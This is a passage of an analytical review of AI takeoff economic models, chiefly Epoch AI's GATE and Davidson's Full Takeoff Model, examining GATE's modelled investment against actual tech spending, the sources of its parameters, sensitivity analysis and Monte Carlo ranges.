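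*Investor uncertainty* removes the planner's certainty that AI will eventually do every task. The user assigns probabilities to several possible ceilings on automation. In Epoch AI's example, investors see a 50% chance that AI can never do more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it can do everything. Once AI passes the halfway mark, they rule out the lowest ceiling. The documentation splits that ceiling's 50% equally between the other two, which gives 55% and 45%. But the equation in the paper scales the other two up in proportion, which gives 60% and 40%.

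In GATE, the true limit on automation is always the highest one considered possible. Investors who doubt that automation will get that far spend less at first, but their doubts always turn out to be wrong. The add-on can therefore show how doubt delays automation. To simulate automation stopping at 80%, the user has to set 80% as the highest possible limit.

The third add-on assumes *no labour reallocation*, so everyone stays in their original task even after AI takes it over. Without the add-on, the planner can instantly move people from automated tasks to the ones that AI cannot do. Suppose that AI does half of all tasks in unlimited quantity and ordinary capital stays the same. With the default ρ of −0.65, output rises to 3.1 times its starting level if people can move, and to twice that level if they cannot. Epoch AI acknowledges that neither extreme is realistic, but the truth should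 lie between them.

### The $25 trillion puzzle

With its default settings, GATE's planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of GWP, according to Potlogea and Ho. This is almost as much as the world now saves for all purposes, which is about 27% of output according to the GATE paper. Davidson caps spending on compute at 10% of GWP.

Potlogea and Ho explain the figure by the size of the potential gain, since AI that could do all work would capture much of the $50 trillion or so that people earn each year. If extra spending now would bring full automation forward from 11 years away to 10, the gain would be about one year of that output. At a 5% discount rate, $50 trillion of output ten years from now is worth about $30 trillion today, so spending $25 trillion could pay off. This rough calculation ignores that richer people value extra output less, which would reduce the benefit,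 and that growth continues after automation, which would increase it.

The paper's estimates of actual annual spending at the start of 2025 are $200 billion for compute, $100 billion for hardware research and $5 billion for software research. The total is about 0.3% of GWP, or roughly one eightieth of the planner's choice.

Figures from company accounts are similar. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $257 billion on data centres and other fixed assets in the first nine months of 2025, according to the Turkish finance site Hisse.net (*Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*). They spent $113 billion of that in the third quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. If they spent at least as much in the fourth quarter, their total for the year was at least about $370 billion.

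The same companies spent $497 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 93% more than a year earlier. Their guidance for the whole of 2026 adds up to $720–740 billion, according to a tally by the analyst Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. This is about 0.7% of GWP, and the planner's figure for 2025 is more than 30 times as large. The total includes some spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. It also leaves out other companies, such as SpaceX, which planned to invest $88 billion in 2026, but including them would not come close to closing the gap.

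GATE's add-ons close only part of the gap between modeled investment and actual spending. The research wedge alone barely changes modeled investment in 2025. Adding investor uncertainty, with a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks, lowers it from 24% to about 15% of GWP. That is still around $16 trillion, more than 40 times what the four companies spent.

Uncaptured benefits could explain much more of the gap than the simulation implies. As the calculation above suggests, a wedge of 10 may reduce expected progress only modestly, but the wedge applies only to research. Competition can also keep a company from earning much on its data centres or trained models, because rivals push prices down and customers get most of the gain. The planner counts that gain in full, while a company counts only its own revenue, and GATE has no setting for this difference.

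Uncertainty had a larger effect, and Potlogea and Ho tested a fairly optimistic version of it, in which the simulated investors thought full automation had a 50% chance of being possible and knew exactly how much compute it would take. Real investors may think full automation is much less likely, or expect it to take decades longer. Potlogea and Ho also mention that the cost of automating physical work is unknown, and that investors may avoid unfamiliar risks, assume the future will resemble the past, or copy each other.

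Expected taxes and regulation are harder to assess. Investors might hold back because they fear that governments would tax away unusually high profits or stop AI from doing certain jobs. Potlogea and Ho list both possibilities but do not estimate their effects. The fear of taxes can also explain caution only among investors who already expect AI to make extraordinary profits.

Market power could raise or lower investment. A company with little competition may build less capacity to keep its prices high, while companies competing for a future monopoly may build more than a planner would. The GATE paper lists such strategic behaviour among the things its planner cannot represent.

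GATE's planner can also move a quarter of world output into AI in one year without having to raise money. A company that tried to follow this plan would need cash, loans or willing shareholders, and would run out of money almost immediately. The four companies' operations brought in $498 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost exactly what they invested. In the third quarter, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together spent $45 billion more than their operations earned, according to Finance.ua, and the four companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. Slower growth in Google's search business contributed to that fall, so the fall does not reflect only investors' view of AI spending.

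Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model itself may also be "misspecified in important ways that are observable to investors". One reason to suspect this is that they consider the growth it predicts for 2027 extremely unlikely. The $25 trillion investment makes sense only because the planner expects rapid automation and growth to follow, so if the predicted growth is too fast, the investment is probably too high.

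Potlogea and Ho conclude that the simulations should make people somewhat more likely to believe that the world invests too little in AI, although they add that AI's possible harms count against spending more. The gap between simulated and actual investment is weak support for that conclusion on its own, because investors may be missing an enormous opportunity or may know about obstacles that GATE leaves out. The rise in spending from 2025 to 2026 does not show which is true either, because companies could have good commercial reasons to double their investment without expecting AI to do all human work.

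## Where do the parameter values come from?

GATE's planner chooses its $25 trillion budget as if the model's parameter values were certain, so the budget is only as reasonable as those values. Epoch AI lists 35 parameters in the online documentation, and an appendix to the technical paper explains how the developers chose most of the values. Some are direct measurements, and others are measurements of something the developers considered similar, such as chip failures in one old supercomputer. The rest are judgements, often round numbers from somewhere in the middle of the range suggested by several rough arguments. The table sorts some of the main inputs this way.

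| Input | Default | Range open to users | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | $110 trillion | $105–115 trillion | Measured |
| World labour force | 3.6 billion | 3.4–3.8 billion | Measured |
| Computation per dollar of chips | 10^18 FLOP a year | 10^17–10^19 | Measured |
| Time needed to expand chip supply | 2 years | 1–4 years | Borrowed |
| Tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5–20% | Borrowed |
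| Substitution parameter, ρ | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Borrowed |
| Steepness of compute adjustment costs, χ | 4 | 3–5 | Judged |
| Software ceiling, compared with 2025 | 10^4 | 50–10^8 | Judged |
| Computation to replace a worker on the hardest task | 10^24 FLOP a year | 10^22–10^26 | Judged |
| FLOP gap, as a fraction | 0.55 | 0.4–0.8 | Judged |
| Full-automation training requirement | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33–10^41 | Judged |

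The highest value allowed for world output is about 10% above the lowest. For the full-automation training requirement, the highest value is 100 million times the lowest.

### Measured inputs

World output and the labour force come from World Bank figures for 2023, with some growth added to output. The price of computation comes from Nvidia's H100, a chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and costs $30,000 to $40,000.

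Other starting values need more guesswork. To estimate world spending on chip research, GATE's developers took Intel's $17.5 billion and assumed that about 100 companies do significant research, with the second spending half as much as Intel, the third a third as much, and so on. That gives about $90 billion, which they rounded up to $100 billion. The rule fits their company data fairly well. It predicts $40 billion for the top five, and the five they list spent $37 billion.

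The figure for software research has weaker support. About 20,000 people wrote machine learning papers in 2019, so the developers assumed 50,000 researchers today at $100,000 each, or $5 billion a year. That may be well out of date, because *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Epoch AI data in which the number of people working at AI laboratories has grown by roughly 140% a year since the release of ChatGPT.

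GATE's starting stock of compute looks too small. Two outside estimates put the world's total at about 1 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP a year, and GATE's developers divided this by roughly ten because AI could not use all of it. But at GATE's price, the resulting 10^28 FLOP a year is only $10 billion worth of chips, while the model starts with $200 billion a year in compute spending. With GATE's adjustment costs, that $200 billion would buy only about $13 billion worth of chips at normal prices. Buyers spending at about that rate paid $30,000 to $40,000 for an H100, so their adjustment costs were far smaller.

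### Values borrowed from other settings

GATE's 30% annual loss of chips is based on data from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. Titan's 18,688 graphics chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, which implies a loss of about 36% a year, but replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer. GATE's developers say the 30% also covers chips that become obsolete, but the Titan data only measure breakdowns.

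The value of ρ comes from studies of the whole economy. The value of η, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value, comes from a review of 2,735 estimates of how people spread their spending over time. The American estimates imply an η of about 1.7. GATE uses a lower value because people in richer countries seem more willing to shift spending between years, and the simulated population gets rich quickly. All of this evidence comes from economies growing at ordinary rates.

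For compute adjustment costs, GATE's developers had data on how long the chip industry takes to expand but not on how much it costs to expand faster. They based the two-year timescale on a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which found that construction took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. They set the steepness, χ, by analogy with ordinary capital, which has an exponent of 2 in GATE. They chose 4 because they reasoned that chips need a more complicated supply chain. The appendix does not test that choice against prices during a real boom.

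Indirect evidence also supports GATE's assumption that 10% of tasks are automated at the start. Spending on compute rose from nothing to about 0.1% of GWP by the 2000s, and GATE's equations produce that share only when about 10% of tasks are automated. The developers also cite Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that automation changed the task content of production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. Their study covers all automation, including machines that use hardly any computation.

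This parameter is mainly there to give the compute used to run AI some value on the first day, though that value is still very small. GATE's starting compute, spread evenly over the easiest 10% of tasks, would run about 3 trillion digital workers, or more than 800 for every human worker. Adding more digital workers hardly raises output, so nearly all of the gain has to come from automating new tasks.

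### The training requirement

GATE's full-automation training requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP is a rough central estimate from Cotra's 2020 report, which compared AI training with biological processes, including the development of a human brain and evolution. For example, if a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, it does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. GATE's requirement is far higher because Cotra gave weight to several comparisons, most of which imply much more computation.

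GATE's default compute requirement for full automation is about 3 × 10^36 FLOP. That is about 60 billion times the largest training run in its starting data, 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, so no existing system comes close enough to test the figure. Davidson's median of 10^36 is close to GATE's because both started from Cotra's work, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Davidson's figure covers only cognitive tasks, while GATE's also covers physical work and is only three times as high.

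The units may also be wrong. Cotra's requirement assumes 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 software. Better software reduces the number of operations needed, and the appendix mentions no conversion. If software improved by 70% a year between 2020 and 2025, GATE's own assumption about the current pace, the requirement should be about 14 times lower, or 10^35.3. If it improved threefold each year, the requirement should be about 240 times lower, or 10^34.1. Both figures are well inside the range of 10^33 to 10^41, but either correction would lower the default.

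### The FLOP gap

Davidson set the FLOP gap directly, at four orders of magnitude. GATE sets it as a fraction of the distance between today's largest training run and the full-automation requirement. With the defaults, AI starts to automate new tasks at:

36.5 − 0.55 × (36.5 − 25.7) ≈ 30.6

These numbers are exponents of ten, so this is the threshold of roughly 10^30.5 FLOP given earlier, and the gap is about six orders of magnitude. The gap is set as a fraction, so changing the requirement also moves the starting point. Automation begins at 10^29.0 FLOP with a requirement of 10^33, and at 10^32.6 with a requirement of 10^41.

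The default fraction of 0.55 comes from a guess about when AI will be able to automate work. Some studies expect it to be able to automate a substantial share within about a decade. GATE's developers assumed that training compute would grow by five orders of magnitude in that time, to about 10^30.5 FLOP. With a fraction of 0.55, automation starts at that level of compute.

That reasoning depends heavily on the growth trend. Growth of five orders of magnitude in a decade is about 3.2 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts recent growth for the most compute-intensive models at about five times a year. At that pace, compute would reach 10^32.7 FLOP by the end of the decade, and the same argument would give a fraction of 0.35, below the lowest value that GATE's developers recommend. Better software would raise effective compute further, and their five orders of magnitude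 seem to leave it out.

The developers set the recommended range in a similar way. For the low end, they assumed that two orders of magnitude of compute could take AI from insignificance to automating half the economy, doubled that to cover the other half, and rounded the result up to 0.4. For the high end, they assumed that automation would begin to rise after only two more orders of magnitude. Epoch AI says it chose a broad range because it has "only weak evidence" for the parameter.

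### The cost of running digital workers

In GATE, the easiest task takes the least computation to run, 10^15 FLOP a year. This figure is based on optical character recognition, one of the first jobs that neural networks took over. An early network called LeNet-4 needed about 260,000 multiplications and additions to read a character. GATE's developers rounded this up to a million FLOP per character and assumed 20 characters a second. That comes to 6 × 10^14 FLOP a year, which they rounded up to 10^15.

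The highest value, 10^24 for the hardest task, comes from Carlsmith's (2020) estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. The developers raised this about thirtyfold because brains are very efficient.

The appendix gives no support for the values in between. GATE joins the two ends with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which strongly affects the price of labour. At 2025 chip prices, the chips for one digital worker cost a tenth of a cent on the easiest task, about $30 on a task halfway along the scale, and $1 million on the hardest. Davidson assumed that every digital worker needs 10^16 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP a year. By comparison, most tasks in GATE are extremely cheap once AI can do them. A different curve between the same two ends could make the middle tasks thousands of times more expensive.

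GATE's limit on extra inference is also generous. Its default of five orders of magnitude is based on work by Villalobos and Atkinson, who found that an AI developer could increase inference by two to six orders of magnitude, depending on the task, in exchange for less training, or cut inference by one order of magnitude in exchange for more training. GATE's developers added four, the midpoint of the first range, and one. Yet the main text of GATE's paper says that even combined techniques rarely cover more than a few orders of magnitude.

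### The software ceiling

GATE's developers call the maximum efficiency of AI software "highly speculative". They considered three ways to estimate it, and the answers are far apart.

One starts from a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke about how many parameters (adjustable numbers) a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. The minimum is the number of data points times the number of dimensions in the data. The developers applied this to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using 1,000 data points and 40 dimensions, which gives 40,000 parameters. With 400 pieces of data for each image, training takes:

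6 × 40,000 × (1,000 × 400) ≈ 10^11 FLOP

The factor of 6 is a standard rule for the number of operations needed per parameter per data point. The best image classifier in the comparison used 4 × 10^21 FLOP, so the calculation suggests software could improve by ten orders of magnitude.

However, 1,000 is the number of categories in ImageNet, and the theorem needs the number of images, which is about 1.28 million in the standard training set. With that figure, the minimum rises to about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, and the possible improvement falls to 4.4 orders of magnitude.

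The developers also considered Davidson's comparison with the brain. If AI that can do everything takes 10^36 FLOP to train now, and could eventually take only the 10^24 that a person's brain uses in 30 years, software could improve by 12 orders of magnitude. Their remaining argument was that software efficiency had grown by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for a decade, or four in total, and they thought it more likely than not that it would grow by another four.

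The default of four orders of magnitude matches that last argument. It also happens to be close to the corrected ImageNet figure, but neither calculation is much evidence about the limits of software for work in general.

### Values that do not match

The technical paper and the online documentation give different values for several inputs, and the paper sometimes disagrees with itself:

| Input | Technical paper | Online documentation |
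|---|---|---|
| Software ceiling | 10^4 in the table, 10^5 in the text | 10^4 |
| Range for the software ceiling | 50 to 10^8 | 100 to 10^12 |
| FLOP gap fraction | 0.55 in the table, 0.52 in a heading | 0.55 |
| Yearly spending on software research | $5 billion in the table, $10 billion in a heading | $5 billion |
| Exponent on software research spending, λ | 0.0625 in the table, 0.14 in the text | 0.14 |
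| Returns to software research | 0.44 (implied by the exponents) | 1.25 |

Most of these look like leftovers from earlier drafts. The difference in returns to research is more serious, because a value above 1 can make progress speed up once AI does the research. The paper's lower value could be deliberate, since part of any extra research money goes to higher salaries, but the documentation lists 1.25 next to the same λ.

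GATE's developers wanted software efficiency to start out doubling every 16 months, which is growth of about 70% a year. But the model's equation, as written, uses 0.7 as a continuous growth rate, which doubles efficiency in 12 months. If a program updated the economy once a year, 0.7 would give the intended pace, but the rate for chips would be slightly too low, because the developers converted that one to a continuous rate.

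### How fast software improves

Even a 12-month doubling time would be slow compared with most measurements. GATE's developers had three estimates: 16 and 9 months for image classification, and 8 months for language models. They chose 16 months, the slowest, because they expected progress towards automating all tasks to be slower than progress on narrow tests. The language model study, which Ho and others at Epoch AI published in 2024, covered 231 models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives that study's 95% confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months, which excludes GATE's 16 months.

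Later estimates of software progress are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score for 179 models. They then compared models within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in each family share a training recipe, so differences in their scores should reflect compute alone. They credited better software with any improvement at the frontier that compute could not explain.

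On this measure, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six every year, but the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. Two of the LLaMA families imply factors of four and five, while LLaMA 3.1 implies 20. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the last figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

Two studies that use other kinds of data give lower numbers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3.5 times a year, using data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete. This estimate is closer to what GATE needs, because the tasks resemble paid work and the figure includes improvements made after a model's main training run. But the estimate of compute's effect comes from only two model families. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model to reach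 a given test score fell by 5 to 10 times a year, or about 3 times after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

The last column of this table shows how long software would take to improve 10,000-fold, GATE's ceiling, if each pace stayed constant:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Years to improve 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| GATE's default | 1.7 times | 17 |
| The 2024 study of 231 language models | 2.7 times | 9 |
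| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 8 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | 7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 5 |

In GATE, software would take longer than 17 years to reach its ceiling, because progress slows as it gets closer. If software really improves threefold or more each year, either it will reach the ceiling within about a decade or the ceiling is too low.

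Estimates outside this range mostly measure something else. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest training run that reaches each capability level after another model has already reached it. Copying a known result is easier than achieving it first, so 60 times a year is too high for a model of the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the progress at the frontier to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold, while software improvements shared across the industry added a factor of only 7.5. That analysis excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also finds that some developers need up to 61 times less compute than others for the same capability.

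Software progress may also not be separate from compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important innovations help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Two of them may explain most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. If so, much of the measured gain came from companies training bigger models. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether software helps equally at every scale, so they assumed that it does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this assumption as a weakness of current estimates. Epoch AI suggests in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* that most of the gains may instead come from better training data.

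In GATE, software improves only through spending on software research, so if the planner stopped buying chips but kept paying researchers, software would keep improving until it neared the ceiling. But if new algorithms need larger training runs to be useful, a chip shortage would also slow software progress, and GATE would overestimate how much research could make up for the shortage.

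## Which parameters change the results most?

Many of the values in both models are rough guesses, but a bad guess matters only if it changes the results. Nobody knows the physical limit on how cheap computation can get, for example, but Davidson says in *Takeoff speeds report* that the limit has little effect on his results as long as it is at least 10^25 FLOP per dollar. Modellers find the guesses that matter through sensitivity analysis, in which they change a model's inputs, run it again and compare the results.

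### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method starts with every parameter at its central value. The modeller sets one parameter to a low value and then a high value, notes how the result changes, and puts it back before changing the next. GATE has 35 parameters, so this would take 71 runs. The results are easy to interpret because each change has a single cause.

The weakness of this method is that inputs can interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. A formula from *Takeoff speeds report* shows how. Ignoring bottlenecks, Davidson puts AI's contribution to yearly economic growth at:

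0.5 × f × g

AI adds 0.5 × f × g to yearly economic growth, where f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI does, g is the yearly growth of effective compute, and 0.5 is roughly the share of world income that pays for cognitive work. If effective compute grows by 100% a year and AI does 60% of cognitive tasks, AI adds about 30 percentage points to growth.

Suppose f could be 20% or 80%, and g could be 50% or 200%. AI's contribution to growth is then:

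| | Compute grows 50% a year | Compute grows 200% a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI does 20% of tasks | 5% | 20% |
| AI does 80% of tasks | 20% | 80% |

Raising either input alone adds 15 percentage points to the starting 5%. A modeller who tested them separately and added the effects would expect 35% with both raised, but the formula gives 80%.

### Changing everything at once

A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together across their whole ranges. It then divides the variance of the results, a measure of how spread out they are, among the inputs. The best-known shares are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index of an input X for a result Y is:

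S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the average result at a given value of X while everything else varies. In the example, AI's average contribution is 12.5% when it does 20% of tasks and 50% when it does 80%. If all four combinations are equally likely, the difference between those averages accounts for about 42% of the variance. Compute growth accounts for another 42%, and the remaining 15% or so comes from the interaction between the two. An input's total index includes its interactions, so it is about 58% for each input.

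These shares depend on the ranges assumed for the parameters as well as on the model. If AI's share of tasks could only be 40% or 60%, its first-order index would fall from 42% to about 10% with the same formula. A parameter can therefore rank high because the model is sensitive to it or because its value is very uncertain.

Global analysis also needs many more runs. A common way of estimating the indices takes about 1,000 runs per input plus 2,000 more, which would be about 37,000 for all of GATE's parameters.

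### The date of automation and the speed of growth

The ranking of parameters also depends on which result the modeller looks at. The date of full automation depends mainly on how much effective compute automation requires and how quickly effective compute grows. GATE's range for that requirement covers eight orders of magnitude. If effective compute in the largest training run grows by one order of magnitude a year, going from the bottom to the top of the range delays full automation by eight years. If it grows by half an order a year, the delay is sixteen years.

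How fast the economy grows depends more on how long automation takes from start to finish. In GATE, a higher requirement also widens the FLOP gap, which lengthens the transition. The table assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year and, purely for illustration, that automating everything multiplies world output by ten.

| Training requirement | New automation starts | Full automation | Average yearly growth in between |
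|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | after 3.3 years | after 7.3 years | 77% |
| 10^36.5 FLOP (default) | after 4.9 years | after 10.8 years | 47% |
| 10^41 FLOP | after 6.9 years | after 15.3 years | 31% |

In this simple calculation, changing only the gap affects growth during the transition but not the date of full automation. At the default requirement, GATE's recommended range for the gap is 4.3 to 8.6 orders of magnitude. Full automation arrives after 10.8 years at both ends of that range, but average growth during the transition is about 70% with the narrow gap and 31% with the wide one. The gap therefore affects growth almost as much as varying the requirement across its whole range of eight orders of magnitude.

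In a full simulation, AI that can do some of the work speeds up the rest, which would change the date of full automation. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy gives three scenarios that include this effect. If full automation of cognitive work requires 10^33, 10^36 or 10^39 FLOP, it arrives in 2038, 2044 or 2050 respectively, about two years later for each extra order of magnitude. Cotra's framework, which leaves out AI's help, gives 2043, 2050 and 2062 for the same requirements.

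These scenarios do not isolate the effect of the requirement, because Davidson also widened the FLOP gap from three orders of magnitude to four and then six. A wider gap by itself makes full automation happen earlier, so full automation in the hardest scenario would come later than 2050 if the gap were still three orders of magnitude.

### The ranking for the Full Takeoff Model

Epoch AI ran a one-at-a-time test of the Full Takeoff Model. It moved each parameter from a "conservative" value, which usually makes the transition slower, to an "aggressive" one, which usually makes it faster, and held the others fixed. Davidson concluded in his summary for Open Philanthropy that these parameters matter most for how long AI takes to get from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, in this order:

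1. The effective compute needed to train AI that can do everything.
2. The FLOP gap.
3. The parallelisation penalty, which sets how much faster research goes when research effort doubles.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier it is for AI to automate chip and software research than other work.
6. How much the research tasks that AI cannot do hold back progress.
7. How far longer thinking can make up for a smaller training run.

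Epoch AI calls this test a "superficial sensitivity analysis". The summary ranks the parameters without giving the size of each effect, though other results in it show the size of some.

Davidson repeated his random sampling with a median training requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below his usual one. The median date of full automation moved nine years earlier, from 2043 to 2034, and the median transition shortened by about 40%, from 2.9 years to 1.7.

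Davidson gives two reasons why easier automation means a faster transition. First, a low compute requirement rules out a wide gap. If full automation took only 10^30 FLOP, a gap of eight orders of magnitude would mean that AI trained with 10^22 could do 20% of cognitive tasks, but the largest run in 2022 had already used more than 100 times that much. Second, developers would reach the gap while their largest run used only a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross much of it quickly by raising that share. A one-at-a-time test holds the gap fixed, so it captures only the second effect.

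The share of chips also explains why the size of the gap matters so much. Without AI's help, crossing Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years, but crossing a gap of two orders would take only two or three years, because the rising share covers about one order of magnitude in either case.

Software progress also affects the date of full automation. Davidson assumed that software efficiency would double every 2.5 years without AI's help, although most measurements suggested one to two years. He estimated that assuming a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years. Including AI's help in the model brought it forward by about six years, a larger effect than most single parameters have.

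### The parallelisation penalty

The third parameter on Davidson's list is the exponent λ from the research equations. A lower λ means a larger penalty for having more researchers work at the same time. At 0.7, ten times as many researchers do about five times as much useful research in a year. At 0.1, they do only 1.3 times as much, because they mostly duplicate each other's work.

The forum post *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* reports that lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 in the online model delayed full automation by an amount that depended on the other settings. The delay was five years on the central settings (from 2040 to 2045), two years on the aggressive settings, and more than five years on the conservative settings.

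Changing λ without adjusting the returns to research may also leave a model that no longer fits the past. Modellers choose those returns so that the equations match past progress. A lower λ means that past research achieved less, so the returns must be higher to produce the same progress. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* shows that the lower λ and the higher returns cancel out exactly while research spending grows at a constant rate.

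The changes do not cancel once spending speeds up. Progress then takes longer to respond, and the equations imply that the delay is inversely proportional to λ. In Davidson's example, annual spending growth jumps from 5% to 17%, and cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach 10% growth. With λ at 0.7, progress would take about 11 years to speed up by the same proportion, and at 0.1 it would take about 80. The effect on the whole simulation is much smaller, probably because AI increases research effort far faster than 17% a year.

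### How fast GATE's economy grows

GATE needs its own tests, because its planner chooses investment. Potlogea and Ho published these growth rates for gross world product:

| Settings | Stage | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2027 | 23% |
| Default | AI can do 30% of tasks | above 20% |
| Default | AI can do about 50–70% of tasks | above 30% |
| All three add-ons | AI can do 40% of tasks | 12% |
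| All three add-ons | Around full automation | above 30% |

GATE's default path has been called "far too aggressive to be plausible". Most of the other figures are tied to the share of tasks that AI can do, so they could still be informative if automation came later than GATE predicts. But they would change if automation progressed more slowly, because the same gain in output would be spread over more years.

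The add-ons represent research benefits that developers fail to capture, investors' doubts about full automation, and workers who cannot change tasks. With default settings, growth when AI can do 40% of tasks must be above 20%, so the add-ons together cut it by roughly half. Potlogea and Ho switched on all three at once, so this test does not show how much each contributes to the slowdown.

They also made the tasks harder to substitute for one another by lowering ρ, and found that this typically fails to prevent a large acceleration. A rough calculation with GATE's production function suggests why. Suppose the share of tasks that AI can do rises from 10% to 50% in 2.7 years, which is about what GATE's default curve implies if effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. Suppose also that AI does those tasks in unlimited quantity and that the stock of ordinary capital stays the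 same. Average yearly growth is then:

| | People move to other tasks | People stay in their old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Default ρ (−0.65) | 44% | 25% |
| Strongest bottlenecks GATE allows (ρ = −5) | 19% | 3% |

With stronger bottlenecks alone, growth is 19%, because people who leave automated tasks add to output elsewhere. Only keeping people in their old tasks gives 25%. Together, the two changes cut growth to 3%, about the recent rate. Changing one parameter at a time would not show this combined effect, and neither would the published test of the add-ons, which left ρ at its default.

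The combination is extreme, because real workers change jobs and an economy growing this quickly would also build more ordinary capital. Still, it shows that GATE's fast growth could continue despite each obstacle alone but disappear when two occur together.

### Investment, bottlenecks and the FLOP gap

The *GATE* paper lists several "crucial parameters" that users can change: how strongly AI and human work complement each other, the returns to research, the cost of expanding capital quickly, the limits on chip efficiency and the requirements for full automation. The list is not a ranking, and it leaves out η, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value.

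η could matter a great deal in a fast-growing economy. In growth theory, a planner invests until the yearly return falls to the discount rate plus η times the growth rate of consumption per person. If consumption per person grows at 20% a year, GATE's default η of 1.45 requires a return of 34%. At 1.7, the value that American estimates imply, the required return is 39%. With consumption growing at 3%, the same change raises it only from about 9% to 10%. Models of this kind also use η to measure how much people dislike risk, so it would affect how the planner responds to uncertainty about automation.

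The effect of η therefore depends on anything that speeds up growth, including a narrow FLOP gap or a mild ρ. For example, a narrow gap concentrates the gains from automation in a few years, which raises the return to investment but also makes the planner less willing to give up consumption beforehand. Changing η with everything else at its default would measure only one case of this tradeoff.

### Errors in GATE's solver

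Each GATE run also depends on the program finding the planner's best plan. Epoch AI warns that optimisation problems make the results unreliable for some ranges of parameters. Davidson's model avoids this problem because it calculates each time step from fixed rules, without optimising a plan.

A sensitivity test compares two runs, so it includes the solver's errors in both. Suppose changing a parameter really raises growth from 22% to 23%, but each run can be wrong by two percentage points. The test could then show growth falling from 24% to 21% or rising from 20% to 25%. The problem is worst for small changes, where the solver's error can be larger than the effect, and at the ends of the ranges, where the program may be less reliable.

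Solver errors could also distort a global sensitivity analysis. If they vary erratically as the inputs change, the analysis might show strong interactions between inputs where none exist.

Epoch AI advises users to repeat a strange result with slightly different settings. This can catch a sudden jump, but users are unlikely to recheck a wrong answer that looks reasonable. They can also test results against economic logic. Lowering the cost of expanding chip supply cannot make the planner worse off, because every plan that was affordable before is still affordable. If the total value of consumption falls after such a change, the solver has missed a better plan.

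Neither the documentation nor the article by Potlogea and Ho includes a global sensitivity analysis of GATE. Potlogea and Ho say that its predictions are sensitive to key parameters, though less than they had expected. They also found significant accelerations in growth "more often than not", but that frequency depends on the settings they chose, so it is not a probability that growth will accelerate. A modeller could make a global analysis more manageable by finding the handful of inputs that matter most and fixing the rest. With six inputs, the same method would take about 8,000 runs. That is fewer than the 10,000 that Epoch AI ran for Davidson's model, although each GATE run has to solve an optimisation problem.

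## What does a Monte Carlo range from these models cover?

A Monte Carlo simulation runs a model many times with random inputs to show how the results vary. Davidson's range of 0.8 to 12.5 years for the length of the transition comes from Epoch AI's 10,000 runs of the Full Takeoff Model. The range contains 80% of the simulated transitions that finished by 2100. The real transition has an 80% chance of falling inside it only if Davidson chose the right input ranges and equations, and all 10,000 runs used the same equations.

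### How Davidson drew the inputs

Davidson gave each parameter a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and the other half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half the distribution is log-uniform, so ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely. For example, a draw between 1 and 4 is as likely to land between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4.

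For example, Davidson's best guess for the returns to software research was 1.25, and he tested values from 0.8 to 5. If the Monte Carlo range has the same endpoints, a quarter of the draws fall below 1, a quarter between 1 and 1.25, a quarter between 1.25 and 2.5, and a quarter above 2.5. Three quarters of the runs would start with returns above 1, where software progress can speed up without new chips. The average draw would be about 1.9, because the range extends much further above the best guess than below it.

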